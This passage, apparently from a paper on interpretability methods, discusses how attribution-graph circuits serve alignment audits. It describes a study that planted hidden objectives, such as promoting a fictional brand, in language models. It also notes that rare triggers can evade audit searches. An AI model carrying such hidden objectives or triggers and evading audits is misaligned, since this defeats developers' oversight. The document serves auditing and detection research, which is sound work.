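An alignment audit investigates whether a model that seems well behaved has hidden objectives its developers didn't intend. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits the idea to Marks and colleagues, who trained a misaligned model and judged auditing techniques by how well they helped diagnose the misalignment. Developers have since tried circuits in audits of their own models. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs among the interpretability methods the company tried as practical tools in its alignment assessment.

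An auditor who wants to show that a model has a harmful mechanism needs only one convincing example, so missing other parts of the circuit may not matter. But the claim that the model has no further mechanism for an unwanted behaviour is false if even one exists. A sparse attribution graph can't support this claim by itself, because pruning has removed nearly all of the original edges.

If a false removal here is 1,000 times as bad as a false inclusion, the cutoff is about 0.001. If 1% of edges are real, an edge the auditor knows nothing else about has a p of 0.01, well above the cutoff, so the auditor should keep it until evidence reduces its odds about tenfold. This is similar to Malinsky's reversed test, which keeps an edge when the evidence is inconclusive.

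Tests on models with planted objectives can show what an auditing method is able to find. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers gave two language models hidden objectives by training small additions to them. One objective was to promote a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse. The researchers removed the activity patterns each model shared with a set of reference models, then looked for features in what remained. Some of these features responded most strongly to text that named the brand.

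This is good evidence that the method can uncover an objective, but much weaker evidence that it would uncover all of them. The researchers ranked features by comparing text in which the objective appeared with ordinary text, but a real auditor may not know which text to compare. There were also only three objectives in each of two models, so even if a method found all six, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would be 39%. The researchers also searched only for features, not for every route through which a feature might act.

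An auditor can also support a claim of absence by disabling the known circuit and checking that the behaviour disappears. The reversed test suits this check because the auditor has to show that little of the behaviour remains. But the result becomes less informative as the circuit grows, so an auditor who uses a dense circuit should also disable random sets of edges of the same size for comparison.

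Random prompts can also miss a rare trigger, however many edges the auditor keeps. The auditor has to search for unusual inputs or activate components that are normally idle. If these searches find no trigger, the auditor can claim only that they found none, not that none exists.

### Publishing more than one circuit

The same circuit may serve several of these purposes, so researchers could publish results that don't depend on one cutoff. For example, they could publish nested circuits with tolerances of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 nats, each containing all the edges of the one before.

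Not every method produces a nested series. In EAP, the 100 highest-ranked edges are always among the top 200, at least before any clean-up of disconnected components. ACDC's circuits may not be nested, because each deletion affects later tests. At a higher threshold, ACDC might delete one of two interchangeable edges and then have to keep the other, which it deleted at a lower threshold.

The reversed test for single edges does give a nested series if every edge is measured in the full model. The test deletes an edge when the upper confidence limit for its effect is below the tolerance δ, so an edge with an upper limit of 0.0019 nats is deleted at any δ above 0.0019 and kept otherwise. Researchers could publish the upper limit for each edge and let readers choose δ. If they correct the limits for the number of edges, so that there is a 95% chance that every limit is at least as large as its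 edge's true effect, the guarantee against false removal holds for every δ, even if readers choose it after seeing the results.

One objection is that this freedom makes it easy for researchers to choose whichever circuit supports the explanation they favour. Another is that the series ranks edges by their separate effects, so redundant edges may appear only in the densest circuits or in none of them. Adding edges can also make a circuit less faithful, as it did with the components P, Q and N, so a denser circuit in the series isn't necessarily a better approximation than a sparser one.

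Researchers could instead label each edge "established", "not ruled out" or "ruled out", which correspond to the solid, dashed and missing lines described earlier. The cost rule shows when the middle label is useful. Let $C_U$ be the cost of leaving an edge undecided, such as the cost of further tests or of a more confusing graph. Leaving it undecided is the best choice if

$$\frac{C_U}{C_R} < p < 1 - \frac{C_U}{C_I}$$

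With $C_R$ at 9, $C_I$ at 1 and $C_U$ at 0.2, the researcher would rule out edges with $p$ below about 0.02, call those above 0.8 established and leave the rest undecided. If $C_U$ were 0.9 or more, the researcher would have no reason to leave any edge undecided and would use the single cutoff of 0.1 instead.

These labels could give a false sense of certainty. If researchers test each edge at the 5% level without a correction, they could label up to 1,584 of the 31,680 unimportant edges in the earlier example "established". If they use only a few prompts, almost the whole graph might be "not ruled out". "Ruled out" is also too strong for an edge tested alone, because the edge may be redundant. A more accurate label would be "no effect above δ when ablated alone", with the type of ablation and the prompts stated beside it.

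A third possibility is to publish a sparse graph for people to read and a dense one for computers to check. Tennant and colleagues provide some evidence that people need the sparse one. Their team's first counts of the variables and arrows in published graphs were wrong in 39% of cases, although the median graph had only 29 arrows. Mistakes were more common in larger graphs, partly because there was more to count.

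The dense graph is useful only if someone compares it with the sparse one. Suppose the sparse graph implies that disabling a certain head will make the model answer "John". A researcher can disable that head in a circuit built from the dense graph and in the full model. If the results contradict that prediction, the researcher knows that the sparse graph left out something that matters for it. Software can test many predictions this way, but people still have to decide which ones to test.

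People may also cite the sparse graph to support claims that require the dense one, especially claims that a model doesn't use some piece of information. Comparing the two graphs can't reveal an edge missing from both, such as one from a backup head that stayed inactive on every prompt.
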